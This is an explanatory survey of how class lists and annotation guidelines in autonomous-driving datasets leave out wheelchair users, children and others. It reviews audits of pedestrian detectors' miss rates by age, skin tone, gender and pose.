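Shape is one possible reason for splitting the family. A police officer is about as tall and narrow as any other adult, while a person in a wheelchair is lower and longer. Some detectors group classes by shape. CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, handles pedestrians and traffic cones together because both are tall and thin. The nuScenes benchmark also scores how closely the size of a detected box matches the annotated one, and sizes are harder to match when a class contains very different shapes.

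But shape doesn't explain every exclusion either. Police cars are void, though they are shaped like other cars and could have joined the "car" class. Pushable and pullable objects are void even though they have more than twice the required number of boxes, perhaps because shopping trolleys, luggage and rubbish bins have little in common. The team seems to have made several judgements that its one-sentence rule doesn't cover. Any of them may have been reasonable, but an outsider can't check the reasoning behind dropping wheelchair users.

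### The case for leaving rare classes out

The designers said they were concerned that some categories had only a handful of annotations, which is a problem for scoring. The 503 wheelchair boxes come from the training and validation frames. About 18% of those frames are for validation, so if the boxes are evenly spread, roughly 90 are available for testing. A person who stays in view for a whole scene accounts for about 40 boxes, so those 90 could come from as few as three people. Missing one of them could lower a detector's recall by a third, and nobody could tell whether the detector was bad at detecting wheelchair users or had failed on one difficult case.

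The way nuScenes ranks detectors makes this worse. As Fong and colleagues explain, KITTI has a separate ranking for each class and no overall score, so most researchers compared their detectors on cars alone and neglected the rare classes. The nuScenes team responded with a single ranking in which every class has equal weight. That gives researchers a reason to improve bicycle detection, but it also gives a very small class a lot of influence. If wheelchairs were an eleventh class, a chance swing of 33 points in their AP would move the mean by 3 points, which could easily reverse the order of two closely ranked detectors.

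This is a good reason not to give wheelchairs an equal share of the main score, but it hardly justifies making them void. Merging them into "pedestrian" would have added almost no noise. The team could also have published a separate wheelchair score without counting it in the ranking, or excused detections near wheelchairs, as it did for bicycle racks.

Designers can also accept the noise and count a rare class towards the score. Argoverse 2 does this with wheelchairs, the second-rarest of its 26 classes.

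### Putting dropped classes back

*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) tests how well detectors do when some of the dropped classes return. It uses the original nuScenes annotations to train and score detectors on 18 classes instead of 10. It restores strollers and personal mobility devices as classes and splits "pedestrian" back into its four original categories.

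The researchers' list of 18 classes still leaves out wheelchairs and animals. To get there from 23 categories, they also dropped bicycle racks, combined the two kinds of bus, and combined ambulances with police cars. The word "wheelchair" appears on the axis of one chart, but not in the paper's class counts, class hierarchy or list of detector outputs. Rarity can't explain this omission either, because wheelchairs and animals both have more boxes than personal mobility devices, which are on the list. Later researchers adopted the same list. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "all 18 annotated classes", so its readers wouldn't learn that nuScenes annotators had also labelled wheelchairs and animals.

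Simply retraining on the longer list worked badly. CenterPoint had an AP of 0.1 for children and 0.1 for strollers, so Peri and colleagues changed it in three steps:

- CenterPoint normally has separate output layers for different groups of classes. The researchers replaced these with one shared set, so that rare classes could benefit from what the detector learns about common ones.
- They trained the detector to give each object three labels, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object". Every child then also serves as an example of a pedestrian.
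- They ran a second detector on the camera images and deleted each lidar detection that had no camera detection nearby.

| Version of CenterPoint | Adult AP | Child AP | Stroller AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained on 18 classes | 81.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With shared output layers | 86.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| With three labels per object as well | 86.9 | 0.1 | 8.7 |
| With camera filtering as well | 86.6 | 5.3 | 31.6 |

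The camera filter made the largest difference. It can only delete detections, not add strollers that the lidar detector missed, so the rise in AP from 8.7 to 31.6 must come from removing false alarms. AP can't exceed the share of objects that a detector finds, so the lidar detector must already have been finding at least 31.6% of the strollers, on average over the distance limits, but it also wrongly called many other things strollers.

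The same steps raised mean AP for Argoverse 2's rarest classes, which include wheelchairs, from 30.2 to 35.3. The dataset's makers had published a CenterPoint result of only 14.1 for those classes. Peri and colleagues had already doubled that before adding the three labels and the camera filter, by combining lidar scans more carefully and showing the detector rare classes more often during training. Ordinary engineering choices therefore caused some of the poor performance on rare classes.

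### What a child AP of 0.1 means

A detector with an AP of 0.1 for children may still have detected many of them but labeled them as adults. If a detector found every adult and child in nuScenes but labeled them all as adults, its AP for children would be 0. Its precision for adults would still be 99.0%, because only 2,066 of the 210,306 people it detected would be children.

The real detector often mislabelled children as adults. Peri and colleagues matched detections to annotated people within 2 metres, and more than 90% of the detections matched to children had the label "adult". Some of those were probably correct detections of an adult beside the child, since children and adults are often close together.

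The opposite mistake, labeling another kind of pedestrian as a child, was also common. The researchers devised a more lenient score that ignores these errors, and it raises child AP from 5.3 to 15.2. This means that many of the false "child" detections were of real people. Ignoring confusions with any other annotated object as well raises child AP only to 16.9.

With the shared output layers, average precision for police officers was 1.8, although officers reflect a laser as well as other adults do. The detector's main difficulty was telling kinds of people apart, which is hard because lidar records only a sparse set of points.

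For a car that must stop at a crossing, mistaking a child for an adult is a far smaller error than missing the child, as Peri and colleagues argue. Their AP figures don't show how often the detector missed children altogether. Measuring that would require counting the children with no detection of any kind near them, and also accounting for children who were missed while standing beside an adult, since the nearby detection may be of the adult.

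An adult usually pushes a stroller, so detecting the adult may be enough to protect the baby. The researchers accept this but point out that a stroller can be unattended. They did not test whether better scores for any of these classes lead to safer driving.

### What later detectors can do

Four years later, child AP on the same 18-class test had risen to 29.8 with FOMO-3D, a detector from Yang and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto. FOMO-3D scores 40.1 for strollers and 90.7 for adults, so a large gap remains.

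FOMO-3D combines lidar with two models that other researchers had trained on very large image collections. One, OWLv2, finds objects in images from text descriptions, and its training data included more than 10 billion image-text pairs. The other estimates how far away each pixel is.

Yang and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from by replacing OWLv2 with a detector trained on driving images with about the same class imbalance as nuScenes. Mean AP for the rare classes fell from 27.6 to 12.2, while the common classes stayed at about 80. This is good evidence that a shortage of examples was limiting performance on the rare classes, and supports the nuScenes team's worry about small categories. It also shows that the examples don't have to come from a driving dataset.

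Models like OWLv2 make what a car can recognise less dependent on a dataset's labels. OWLv2 can search for a wheelchair if prompted to. But Yang and colleagues prompted it with the classes they were interested in and trained the rest of their system, FOMO-3D, on nuScenes boxes, so a wheelchair user still has no class in the final output. FOMO-3D is also too slow to run in a moving car. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings instead, but any detector trained on those labels would lack the same classes.

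A simpler method has the best result on the 18 classes. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) trained a lidar detector and a camera detector separately and then combined their detections. The camera detector can therefore learn from any labelled photographs, including sets with more examples of rare classes. In the latest version of the paper, which includes detectors from 2026, the method has a mean AP of 57.0, compared with 54.6 for FOMO-3D.

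The same comparison includes CCF, a 2026 detector that wasn't designed for rare classes. It scored 79.8 on the common classes and 9.2 on the rare ones. Progress on common classes evidently doesn't carry over to rare ones by itself. Ma and colleagues add that detection scores don't fully measure a car's safety, which also depends on how it tracks road users, predicts their movements and plans its route.

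### What newer datasets label

Recent datasets have added classes for new kinds of vehicle more readily than for wheelchair users. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset of lidar recordings from several vehicles and a roadside unit, has ten annotated classes, including one for electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways. It has no class for wheelchair users, children or animals. It defines a pedestrian as someone "traveling on foot", so an annotator who follows the definitions closely cannot assign a person in a wheelchair to any class. A pedestrian with a stroller gets a single box for both, so the detector can learn that the pair is there but not that it includes a baby. For scoring, the team reduced the ten classes to three: vehicles, bikes and pedestrians.

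*MicroVision*, from 2026, follows the same pattern, with two e-scooter classes and none for wheelchairs. Two datasets are too few to establish a trend, but wheelchairs were on city streets long before e-scooters, so newness can't explain why designers left them out.

The nuScenes team looked for more rare examples when it made nuImages, a later set of 93,000 labelled photographs. According to Fong and colleagues, the team chose about three quarters of the photographs because an existing detector gave uncertain results on them, with special attention to rare classes such as bicycles. This method is efficient for finding bicycles that are hard to detect, but it may work less well for wheelchair users or dogs if the detector has no class for them, because it can then miss them without registering any uncertainty. Fong and colleagues recommend that future datasets concentrate even more on rare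 situations, which they say cause most accidents involving self-driving cars.

Much of the detailed labelling of wheelchair users comes from outside the large driving datasets. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), a paper about traffic lights that respond to people who need more time to cross, describes two earlier collections. One has more than 17,000 images from hospitals and other indoor places, with separate classes for people in wheelchairs, people pushing them, and people using crutches or walking frames. The other has 5,819 images and also covers walking sticks and mobility scooters.

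Even these specialist collections have gaps. Liu and colleagues made their outdoor dataset because they knew of no public dataset that both showed people using a range of mobility aids in real outdoor conditions and supported tracking them from frame to frame. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* criticises existing mobility-aid datasets for recording only that a wheelchair is present, when an automated taxi must also identify the type of wheelchair to accommodate the passenger. Its own collection distinguishes wheelchair types but has only 467 images, all for testing.

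## How do annotation instructions and gaps in annotation change who is labelled?

Two datasets can have identical class lists and still cover different people. The class list defines the categories, but only the annotation guideline sets how small, hidden or crowded a person may be before annotators skip them. For example, two teams could label the same street photograph using a single class for people, "pedestrian", and label different people because their guidelines set different limits.

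| In the photograph | Team A's rule | Boxes | Team B's rule | Boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An adult carrying a baby | One box for a person and whatever they carry | 1 | One box per person | 2 |
| A distant boy, 40 pixels wide and 90 tall | Skip anyone under 6,000 pixels | 0 | Label every size | 1 |
| A girl mostly hidden by a van | Skip anyone less than 40% visible | 0 | Label anyone with any part visible | 1 |
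| Ten people at a bus stop | One box, marked as a crowd | 1 | One box per person | 10 |
| A man's reflection in a shop window | Skip reflections | 0 | Label whatever looks like a person | 1 |

Fourteen people are in view. Team A draws 2 boxes and Team B draws 15, one of them around nobody.

Each of Team A's rules has a practical reason. Annotators can't reliably tell what a tiny or mostly hidden figure is, and boxing each person in a crowd is slow. Neither way of handling reflections works well, because boxing them trains the detector to report people where nobody stands, and skipping them trains it to treat clear images of people as background. But three of the rules work against children in particular, because they are small, easily hidden and often carried.

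Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) set the 6,000-pixel minimum in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* because they needed people large enough in the image to judge their age and sex. The area of a box grows with the square of a person's height and shrinks with the square of their distance. A child 1.1 metres tall, with the same proportions as an adult of 1.7 metres, fills 42% as much of the image from the same distance, and so drops below the minimum at 65% of the adult's distance. If equal numbers of children and adults were spread evenly over the ground ahead of the car, 42 children would meet the minimum for every 100 adults who did.

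*AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025), a paper on automating annotation, reports that nuScenes annotators include the rider in a bicycle's box. Cyclists are therefore not counted as pedestrians in that dataset, while Cityscapes gives riders their own class. *Thinking Like an Annotator* (Chang, Ferroni and colleagues, 2023) mentions a dataset whose annotators were told not to label vehicles outside the drivable area. A user who didn't know the rule would mistake the missing labels for carelessness.

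Guidelines also cover cases where annotators are unsure. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, told annotators to pick the older of two age groups in borderline cases. Fernández Llorca's annotators could choose "kid" only for someone clearly distinguishable as a child, up to about 12 years old and visibly smaller than an adult. Otherwise they could choose "unknown". Such rules keep annotators consistent but move borderline children out of the child category, so counts of children tend to be too low.

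### Unpublished instructions

Outsiders can rarely check the instructions that annotators were given. Chang and colleagues tried and failed to obtain them for COCO, ADE20K and Open Images, three of the most widely used image datasets. Two years later, *AutoExpert* identified only two driving datasets with 3D lidar boxes, nuScenes and PandaSet, that had released their official guidelines.

Chang and colleagues proposed reconstructing missing instructions from the finished labels. Their program searches a dataset for the images and short texts that best represent each class. When people compared these reconstructions with the original instructions for nuImages, they preferred the reconstructions 44% of the time. But the program produces no negative examples, so it can't recover the rules about whom to skip. For example, if annotators never boxed carried babies, the labels don't show whether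 the instructions excluded those babies.

More recent work has the same limitation. For *Roboflow100-VL* (2025), Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o draft instructions for 100 image datasets, then corrected the drafts by hand. They acknowledge that the corrected versions may lack the nuance of instructions that annotators and dataset makers work out together.

### Pictures, examples and context

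In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested experimentally how much instructions affect labelling. They wrote three versions of the instructions for outlining surgical instruments in images of operations: a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, and the longer text with pictures. The annotators were 156 professionals from four companies and 708 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They labelled 14,040 images, 4,680 of them using the longer text without pictures.

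The researchers counted a severe error when an annotation didn't overlap the correct outline at all. The longer text made almost no difference to these errors, with a median change of +0.4% across the five groups of annotators. Adding pictures cut them by a median of 33.9%, and every group improved. Once an annotator had found an instrument, pictures made no significant difference to how well they outlined it. So pictures mainly affected whether an instrument got a usable label, especially in difficult images.

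The choice of annotators mattered even more than the pictures. The odds of a severe error with the pictures were 0.37 times the odds with the short text, while a professional's odds were 0.09 times a crowdworker's under the same conditions. The study covers surgical instruments, so it is only indirect evidence about half-hidden children. Still, it suggests that a team worried about missing wheelchair users should add photographs of them to the guideline before adding more text.

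Examples in instructions can also narrow what annotators produce. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 question collections for testing language models. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. For each collection, the researchers identified the most common wording pattern in the examples, such as "How long" at the start of a question about time. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the crowdworkers' questions followed the pattern.

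To check whether the pattern was common only because it suited the task, the researchers compared questions written with and without examples for two of the collections. The pattern was substantially less common without examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused much of the repetition.

This repetition also affected the models. The researchers trained two language models, T5-base and the larger T5-large, on six of the collections. When all the training questions followed the pattern, T5-base scored on average about 16% lower on questions that didn't follow it than on questions that did, and T5-large scored about 8% lower. Training on all the questions reduced these gaps to about 10% and 3%. Today's language models are far larger, so such repetition may affect them less, but a larger model can't make up for examples that nobody collected. An annotation guideline for driving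 images that illustrates "pedestrian" with six upright adults might similarly lead annotators to overlook someone sitting on the kerb, though this study didn't test images.

Annotators also judge differently when they know more about the person the data comes from. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets that people had labelled to train filters for offensive language. In one widely used collection, the label "offensive" had a correlation of 0.42 (where 1 is perfect) with markers of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. A classifier trained on that collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

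The researchers then gave a sample of 1,351 tweets to three separate sets of crowdworkers, with five workers judging each tweet. One set saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often the workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| Instructions | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
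| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The changes were statistically significant except for the effect of dialect on the second question. The study had no independent measure of offensiveness, so it can't show which labels were right. Some workers may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and 75% of all the workers described themselves as White.

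*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) later found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black content as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, reports that these annotators were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Better instructions can reduce this kind of bias, but the choice of annotators still affects whose posts a filter removes.

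### How many people the first annotators missed

In Open Images, Google's collection of about 9 million photographs, the order of the annotation steps left people out. The dataset has five classes for people: person, man, woman, boy and girl. For each training image, a model proposed classes that might be present, and human reviewers confirmed or rejected each one. Annotators then drew boxes only for the most specific confirmed classes.

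If the confirmed classes were "person" and "woman", annotators boxed the women but not the men beside them. In a wedding photograph that Schumann and colleagues give as an example, the bride has a box and the groom does not. In a military photograph, the woman in uniform has no box. Engineers who merge the five classes into "person" before training would teach a detector to treat the groom and the woman in uniform as background.

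In 2021, Schumann's team published new labels for 100,000 of the images. They had asked annotators to draw a box around everyone, then record how old each person looked and how they presented their gender. The number of boxes rose from 357,870 to 454,331, so the original labels had missed about 21% of the people in the new set. They had missed at least one person in 30,474 images.

| Perceived gender presentation | Original boxes | New boxes | Increase |
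| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predominantly feminine | 76,283 | 100,672 | 32% |
| Predominantly masculine | 143,320 | 174,047 | 21% |
| Unknown | 138,267 | 179,612 | 30% |

Schumann and colleagues suggest that language explains part of the difference. English speakers often call a grown woman a "girl" but rarely call a grown man a "boy". If the model proposed only "girl" for a woman, a careful annotator rejected the label, and nobody then drew a box for "woman". Relabelling also accounts for some of the increases, since a woman whom the first annotators had boxed only as "person" could now count as feminine.

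The researchers also measured how strongly each label was associated with missing boxes, using normalised pointwise mutual information. For two events x and y, this is ln[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] divided by −ln p(x, y). It is 0 when the events are independent and positive when they occur together more often than expected by chance. The researchers calculated it for images with missing boxes and for images without, then subtracted the second value from the first. The difference was 0.365 for feminine presentation and 0.251 for masculine. This measure applies to whole images, so it doesn't prove that the missing person was usually a woman; in the wedding image, for example, the missing person was the groom.

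The validation and test images had the same five classes, but annotators followed a different rule and boxed every confirmed class, including the general "person". This reduced one kind of gap without closing the others. Someone was missing from 24% of these images, compared with 33% of the training images. But the total number of boxes rose by 44%, compared with 23% in the training images, so the affected images were missing more people on average.

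Even the new labels are probably incomplete. The team sampled only images in which someone had already confirmed a class for people, so it never checked photographs in which the model had failed to detect any of the people present. The 2026 re-annotation of Cityscapes showed that the problem has persisted since 2021.

### Who is in the driving datasets

Fernández Llorca and colleagues instead studied the people who already have boxes. In 2023, their five annotators recorded the age group, sex, skin tone and means of transport of more than 90,000 such people in six driving datasets. The table gives the results for children and wheelchair users.

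| Dataset | Children | Age unknown | Wheelchair users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | 2.71% | 4.13% | 0% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 0.32% | 1.40% | 0% |
| CityPersons | 2.34% | 5.85% | 0.05% |
| EuroCity Persons | 1.32% | 3.20% | 0.09% |
| BDD100K | 0.94% | 3.64% | 0.08% |
| nuImages | 0.95% | 2.72% | 0.04% |

At these percentages, the people the team planned to examine across all the datasets would include only about 60 wheelchair users. Tsinghua-Daimler is a special case because it consists mostly of cyclists in Beijing.

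The figures for children are uncertain. In every dataset, people of unknown age outnumber children. The size limit also excluded 79% of all people with boxes, and by the earlier arithmetic it would have excluded children more often than adults. If that arithmetic is roughly right, the real share of children among people with boxes could be more than twice the reported share.

Much of the annotators' agreement on age could also be due to chance, because almost everyone they labelled was an adult. All five labelled a shared set of about 5,400 people. Their observed agreement on age (P) was 94.7%, but the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) was already 90.9%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance using the formula (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), was therefore only 0.42. For means of transport it was 0.84, so the scarcity of wheelchair users is much less likely to be a labelling error.

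Before the annotators reached this agreement, they wrote down their answers for the same images in a joint session, compared them and discussed the differences, and the team added what they agreed on to the guideline.

None of this shows who was on the street, because the team examined only people whom earlier annotators had boxed. Anyone those annotators had overlooked, or had skipped because of a rule, was left out of the analysis. If the labels include few wheelchair users, the reason could be that few were on the roads, few were recorded, or annotators boxed few of those recorded.

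### When AI models do the labelling

AI models can now read a guideline and label the data themselves. In *AutoExpert*, Ma and colleagues built such a system for nuScenes. A language model reads each class description and suggests search terms, and an image detector learns from four to eight example photographs per class. The system then converts the detections into 3D boxes. The table compares the AP of a version that used only class names with one that also used the suggested terms and examples.

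| Class | Class names only | With terms and examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 54.4 | 58.8 |
| Child | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Stroller | 27.8 | 21.4 |
| Personal mobility | 0.0 | 9.4 |

With the guideline material, the system could detect personal mobility devices, but its score for strollers fell and its score for children stayed close to zero. As with the lidar detectors on the same classes, the score for children may be low partly because the system labels them as adults. Further improvements to the 3D boxes raised the system's mean AP over all classes from 18.2 to 25.4, still too low for unsupervised labelling. Ma and colleagues note that a guideline gives each class a similar number of examples, but that the underlying models learned from data in which some classes were far more common than others. An AI annotator can therefore carry gaps from its own training into the labels.

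*AutoExpert* also repeats the gaps in the class list it receives. The paper names wheelchairs among the rare, safety-critical classes that other methods neglect, but it uses the same 18-class nuScenes list as Peri and colleagues, which omits wheelchairs. The system will therefore not label a wheelchair user as one, however well it follows the list.

Written instructions don't reliably help AI models annotate images. Robicheaux and colleagues gave two general-purpose models either class names or full instructions for their 100 datasets. With instructions, mean average precision rose from 5.4 to 7.4 for Qwen2.5-VL but fell from 13.3 to 6.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspect that the models had been trained to expect rigid prompts. A smaller specialist detector, trained on ten examples per class, scored 33.3. Both general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow instructions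 better.

AI annotators already label text much like careful people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students worked independently from the same written rules. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and both groups disagreed most on the same texts.

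Unclear rules caused part of the disagreement. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, both the students and the more capable models disagreed substantially less. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to decide where experts should revise the rules.

Disagreement among annotators is useful for finding borderline cases, such as whether a teenager counts as a child, but much less useful for finding people whom the rules exclude. If the guidelines exclude carried babies, thirteen capable models will all skip them, and the experts will see no disagreement that would give them a reason to check.

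## Do detectors miss some people more often, and are the labels the cause?

Since 2019, researchers have found that detectors miss children more often than adults, and this is the largest and most consistent gap between groups. The evidence for a skin-tone gap is much weaker than an early result suggested, and the gap between men and women is small except at night. Labels are probably not the main cause of the children's gap, because the detectors in these studies learned children and adults as one class. Almost nobody has measured whether detectors miss wheelchair users, who often have no usable class, more often than other people.

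In most of these studies, called audits, researchers take images that already have boxes drawn around the people and add labels for age, gender or skin tone. They then run existing detectors on the images and compare the results across groups. A difference in miss rate between groups is called a detection disparity.

### Skin tone and tightly fitting boxes

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) audited detectors on BDD100K, a driving dataset from Berkeley. They divided people into lighter-skinned (types 1 to 3) and darker-skinned (types 4 to 6) groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how easily skin burns in the sun. In a trial, even the same annotator often labeled a small image differently when shown it again, so the researchers kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned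 people in the validation images.

The table shows average precision (AP) for each group at two thresholds, which require detected boxes to overlap annotated boxes by at least 50% or 75%.

| Test | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight detectors trained on COCO, 50% overlap | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| The same detectors, 75% overlap | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| The same, without partly hidden people | 74.6 | 62.1 | 12.5 |
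| One detector trained on BDD100K, 75% overlap | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| The same detector, daytime only | 63.9 | 58.4 | 5.5 |
| The same design, with darker-skinned people given triple weight in training | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |

With the usual rule of 50% overlap between predicted and labeled boxes, the detectors did about equally well for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. They did worse on darker-skinned people only when the boxes had to fit more tightly.

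The gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people remained when the researchers excluded partly hidden people, so those cases can't explain it. Darkness can't explain it either, because the gap also appeared by day. It reversed at night, but the night images showed only 15 darker-skinned people. Giving darker-skinned people more weight in training raised both groups' scores and narrowed the gap only slightly, so the gap doesn't seem to come mainly from training that favours the larger group.

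Annotation rules may explain some of the gap. Wilson and colleagues note that a person's box in BDD100K often includes an umbrella or suitcase, while COCO has separate classes for these, so a detector trained on COCO will draw too small a box around someone with luggage. If the darker-skinned people in these images carried more, this difference in rules would produce a gap at 75% overlap and almost none at 50%. A detector trained on COCO had a gap of 9.5 points at 75% overlap, compared with 6.3 for the same design trained on BDD100K, which fits this explanation. But it is still a guess, because no one has counted how often people in each group were carrying things.

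The sample was also very small. The researchers calculated that a single detector's AP, measured on 100 people, could be off by 17 points, more than any gap in the table. To confirm a true gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They are somewhat reassured by finding the same pattern with many detectors and on the larger training set. But the agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the detectors ran on the same 487 people.

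### Children and adults

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, which contains photographs from streets and other urban places. Brandão labelled the 589 people in the test himself, 7% of them as children. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults. The gap averaged 4 percentage points across all 33 methods and 7 across the best 24. (These appear in the paper as 0.04 and 0.07 "percentage points", but they are fractions.) The miss rate was about 1 percentage point higher for women than for men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

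Seven per cent of 589 is about 41 children, so each child changes the miss rate by about 2.4 points, and the average gap is equivalent to fewer than two children. The audit is also dated, because only two of the methods used deep neural networks, as all current detectors do. Those two had the largest gap, at 11 points.

A later audit by Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, included far more children. It tested eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. Two annotators labelled the age group of 20,115 people, 591 of them children, and a third person settled disagreements. In the final version, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults and 1.19 points higher for women than for men.

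The table gives each detector's results from a check in which the researchers kept all the children and a random 80% of the adults. The first four are general object detectors, and the others were built to detect pedestrians.

| Detector | Miss rate, adults | Miss rate, children | Children's rate divided by adults' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
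| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | 14.3% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.2% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.4% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

The two detectors that are best for adults are also best for children, so choosing either would not trade children's safety for adults'. But their advantage is much greater for adults. PRNet misses nearly nine times as many adults as Cascade R-CNN does, but only a little over twice as many children. As detectors improve, children may make up a growing share of the people they still miss.

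### A skin-tone gap that disappeared

The title of the first version, from August 2023, was based on its reported result that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 points more often than lighter-skinned people. In the final version, the detectors miss lighter-skinned people more often, by 0.44 points.

Two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, had produced nearly all of the original gap. In the first version, both missed 38.78% of darker-skinned people, while YOLOX missed 8.08% of lighter-skinned people and RetinaNet missed 10.76%. The average gap for the other six detectors was about 0.2 percentage points.

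The tables in the two versions suggest that the researchers reran or rescored the general detectors. The miss rates for children are identical in both versions for all four pedestrian-specific detectors but fell for all four general ones, from 52.96% to 42.47% for YOLOX. The large skin-tone gaps also disappeared. In dry weather, for example, YOLOX misses 3.47% of darker-skinned and 4.19% of lighter-skinned people in the final version. A processing error in the first version is the most likely explanation, especially since two differently designed detectors had exactly the same miss rate, but the tables don't show what went wrong.

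The revised result agrees with the 2019 audit, which found almost no gap at 50% overlap, the same threshold that Li and colleagues used. The two results are not entirely independent, because the later audit's skin-tone label counts, 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, match those that Wilson and colleagues had collected for the BDD100K training images. Both results therefore apply only to people who appear large in the image, not to someone far away on a dark street.

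The larger gender gap at night seems more reliable. In the first version, the detectors missed men and women almost equally often by day, but at night they missed women 3.5 percentage points more often. For the four pedestrian-specific detectors, whose results seem unchanged in the revision, the gap at night averaged 4.2 points. The final version also reports wider gaps at night. Nobody has explained this gap, and a missing class can't be the cause because men and women share the same class.

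### Pose and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, studied pedestrians' poses rather than who they are. Their data covers 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, with 17 body joints marked on each. A program classified each person's pose from the joints. For example, it counted the legs as aligned if neither knee was bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs were roughly parallel. The researchers ran eight detectors on the images and counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.25.

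| Comparison | Average difference in miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| Legs aligned, compared with legs apart or bent | 6.8 points higher |
| Elbows straight, compared with bent | 4.9 points higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with from behind | 6.3 points higher |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden, compared with visible | 21.1 points higher |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, compared with visible | 12.2 points higher |
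| An eye, ear or the nose hidden, compared with visible | 4.7 points higher |

With nearly 195,000 people, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the researchers also calculated an effect size, Cohen's h, which is 2(arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂) for miss rates p₁ and p₂. It averaged 0.16 for legs and 0.12 for elbows, both small, but about 0.55 for a hidden ankle or knee. Someone standing behind a parked car is therefore at a much greater disadvantage than someone standing with straight arms. People seen from the side are also a concern, since many of them are crossing the road.

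Poor performance on small figures doesn't explain the pose gaps. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only people taller than 110 pixels, every gap stayed in the same direction and changed by less than 1.5 points.

A shortage of examples doesn't explain these gaps well either. About 75% of the people had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. The detectors did best on people seen from behind, the rarest of the three body orientations. But these shares describe the test images, and the detectors were trained on other datasets, where the shares may differ.

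Training data clearly affects these gaps. When the researchers gave one detector further training on CityPersons, its leg gap at a confidence cut-off of 0.75 fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, while its gap between side and back views rose from 7.7 to 11.5. The further training added both new images and new labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them caused the changes.

### What could explain the children's gap?

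The training labels put children and adults in the same class, "person" or "pedestrian", so the gap isn't caused by children having no class. Labels could still contribute if annotators overlooked many children in the training images. The table compares this explanation with other explanations.

| Possible cause of the children's gap | Best available comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partly hidden bodies | Both audits of age left out heavily hidden people | The gap remains |
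| Darkness | Daytime images only, in the first version of the 2023 audit | 22 points |
| Rain | Dry weather only, in the final version | 21 points |
| Pose | Pose gaps among all pedestrians | Up to 7 points, with no data on age |
| Small boxes | Range of box sizes for children and adults | Children's boxes are smaller, but nobody compared children and adults at equal size |
| Few children in the training data | Fewer adults in the test data | Doesn't test the explanation |
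| Children without labels in the training data | None | Unknown |

The gap between children and adults is about as large without hidden bodies, darkness or rain, though these can make a child harder to detect. Pose may contribute, since Brandão points out that children run, play and bend down more than adults. But pose could explain most of a 20-point gap only if nearly all children combined several hard-to-detect poses that nearly all adults avoided.

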